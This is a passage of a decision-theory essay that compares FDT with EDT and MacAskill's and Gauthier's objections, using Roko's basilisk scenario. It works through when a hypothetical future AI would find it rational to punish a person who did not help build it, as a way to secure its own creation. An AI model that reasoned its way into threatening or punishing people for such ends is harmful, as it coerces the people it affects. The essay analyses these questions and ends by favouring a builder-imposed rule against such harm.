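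The agent's results depend on the measure in the same way. Punishing Ann is a loss for an agent that knows she did not help, but a policy of punishing can still have the better expected result when judged before the agent exists. Someone who uses the second row of the table to defend refusing is using the measure that also favours the agent's threat.

According to the 2026 essay, EDT also does better than FDT in the smoking problem, because people who follow EDT are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. This seems to confuse a difference between groups with the effect of following a theory. If everyone switched to EDT, just as many people would have the lesion, and they would also miss out on smoking.

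Philosophers are divided even about the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The other 47% gave some other answer, many perhaps because they did not know the problem well enough. In the 2020 survey, 39% favoured both boxes and 31% favoured one. These figures do not show how many would refuse a blackmailer after his threat had arrived, because EDT recommends taking one box but also paying him.

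The 2026 essay claims that probably no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. A commenter replied that many accomplished philosophers now work outside universities, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. Neither the essay nor the commenter offers a survey. Another commenter suspected that some supporters are insincere, because someone who expects predictors to study her may do best to praise one-boxing all her life and then take both boxes the first time it really matters.

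### Is logical dependence well defined?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure. Critics consider this gap much more serious than the theory's supporters do.

The 2026 essay argues that FDT does not give a clear answer even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor would rarely run exactly the player's decision procedure. She might instead run a simplified model that nearly always gives the same result. To apply FDT, we have to say whether the model's result would also change in the impossible case where the player's procedure gave a different result than it actually does, and the essay says there is no fact about this.

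One possible repair to FDT relies on how closely two results match. Suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that people who take both boxes tend to have. Learning that one will take one box is then good news, because it suggests that one lacks the gene. The repaired theory therefore recommends one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend both. The repair turns FDT into a version of EDT that chooses policies. Counting only matches between computations does not help, because one could add a small program to the smoking problem that checks for the lesion and makes people ill if it finds one.

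MacAskill asks what makes two computations the same. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works identically, except that it puts a minus sign in front of numbers that ours would show without one, and vice versa. It is unclear whether the two do the same calculation and give the answer in different notations, or do different calculations.

One commenter on the 2026 essay replied that this does not matter, because learning what one calculator shows lets us work out what the other will show. He also described a case where the link can be proved, in which two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. The copies are written in programming languages that differ only in which letters are capitals. One can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, and that swapping the colours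 does not affect the reasoning. So if one copy cooperates, the other does too, even though they are not identical.

Other commenters pointed out that the foundations of causal dependence are unsettled too. A causal decision theorist works out what would happen if someone chose differently by imagining a different choice with the same past. It is hard to define such a change without already using the idea of a cause. Still, experiments can often settle claims about causes, but not claims about logical dependence.

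The proof about the two rooms works because we know both programs. Ann has no program to compare with her own reasoning, so even if the theory's supporters had a satisfactory definition, she would have trouble showing that the agent's decision depended on hers. The agent, in turn, might know a great deal about her brain and still find it unclear whether her vague worry about a vengeful machine counted as a prediction of its decision.

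### The same reasoning for Ann and the agent

Arguments for refusing to give in to threats are hard to separate from arguments for carrying threats out, as a case in which both sides follow FDT shows. Someone could still accept every argument for refusing and hope that none of them also justifies carrying out a threat.

Suppose the agent in the illustration can also study what people wrote before it existed to predict who would give in to a threat. It identifies everyone who would, but mistakes one refuser in 100 for someone who would give in. Its policy is to punish people who do not help if it predicts they would give in, and to spare everyone else. People who would give in can tell what its actual policy is.

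If half of all people are refusers, then for every 100 people who would give in, the agent wrongly threatens one refuser. Of the 101 people it threatens, 99% will help, far more than the 4.8% it needs, so its policy is good. Ann's policy of refusing is also good, because she has only a 1% chance of being threatened by mistake. Her expected loss is 0.25, compared with 2 if she were someone who would give in.

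Suppose Ann is the refuser whom the agent has misjudged, and she finds this out before she chooses. She would lose 2 by helping and an average of 25 by refusing. Under FDT she should still refuse, because if she were willing to help after such a discovery, the agent would have counted her among those who give in. She refuses, and the agent comes to exist. It knows that punishing her will leave it with 99 instead of 100, but under FDT it should punish her anyway, because if it would spare people in her position, those who give in would have known and would not have helped.

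If we defend Ann because her policy was the best one in advance, we cannot criticise the agent on the grounds that punishing her gains it nothing now, since her refusal gains her nothing now either. If we judge both by what they can still achieve, Ann should help once she learns of the mistake, and the agent should spare her if she does not. But an agent known to judge this way would not have been a threat to her in the first place.

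Schwarz asks a question about FDT that makes the case even harder. When we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, may we hold its answers to other problems fixed? If so, Ann could suppose that FDT told her to drop her policy after it failed, while still assuming that FDT tells the agent to punish her. She would then compare losing 2 with losing 25 in the rare cases where the agent makes a mistake.

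But both answers might come from a single principle, that one should keep to a good policy after it has failed. If so, supposing that FDT gave up this principle would also mean supposing that the agent spared people, and Ann would have nothing to fear. FDT might then recommend giving up the principle because the agent would spare people without it. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula has a separate answer for each set of beliefs and observations, which suggests that Ann should hold the agent's answer fixed. But it is hard to say whether that is right without a full account of logical dependence.

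### Could a rule allow refusing but forbid punishing?

MacAskill's principle applies only when there is no uncertainty, so it seems to treat Ann and the agent differently. The agent knows that it will do better by sparing her, so the principle rules out punishing her. Ann does not know whether the agent will ever exist, so the principle allows her to refuse. But this difference depends only on when each of them chooses. If the agent were certain to exist, Ann would lose 2 by helping and 50 by refusing, and the principle would require her to help. It also requires a blackmail victim to pay once the letter has arrived.

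Gauthier's later test also treats refusing and punishing alike. Ann would have lost only 2 if she had never adopted a policy of refusing, and she now loses 25 on average by keeping to it. Under the test she should therefore drop it, just as the agent should drop its threat. This works out well for her in Roko's scenario, because an agent that applies the test will spare her whether or not she is resolute. The test would protect her less well against a blackmailer whose program carries out the threat automatically, because the blackmailer could start the program knowing that Ann would apply the test and pay.

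Concern for Ann makes a policy of punishing her much harder to justify, but does not rule it out. Suppose the agent counts each unit of Ann's loss as a loss of its own. In the illustration, the policy is then worth 60 − 2 = 58 if she responds to it, and 49.5 − 25 = 24.5 if she never helps. Sparing her is worth 50. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if the agent thinks the chance that she responds is above 76%, compared with 4.8% when it did not care about her. If punishing only one refuser in ten were enough to make her help, the threshold would fall to about 24%. Roko's utilitarian agent reasons in this way.

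A rule about harm comes closer to making this distinction. It might allow one to keep to a failed policy only if doing so leaves the other side no worse off than if one had never tried to influence it. Ann may then refuse, because her refusal leaves the agent with the same 0.5 chance of existing as if she had never heard of it. The agent may not punish her, because she would lose 50 that she would otherwise have kept. The rule also lets a blackmail victim refuse, since the blackmailer loses her $1,000,000 through a program she started herself.

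But this rule would also forbid much ordinary punishment. A court that fines a thief leaves him worse off partly to discourage other people from stealing, and most of us would not want courts to stop doing this. We could make an exception for people who have done something wrong. The agent might then claim that Ann did wrong by not helping to build it, because it could have saved people who died. To reject that claim, we would have to say what she owed those people, and whether that included helping to build a machine that might punish her. Decision theories do not settle this, because they take a person's aims as given.

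The agent's builders could design it not to harm people in order to influence what they do, even when a policy of harming them would serve its other aims. They could impose this rule without deriving it from a theory of rational choice. Roko asked for roughly this kind of agent.
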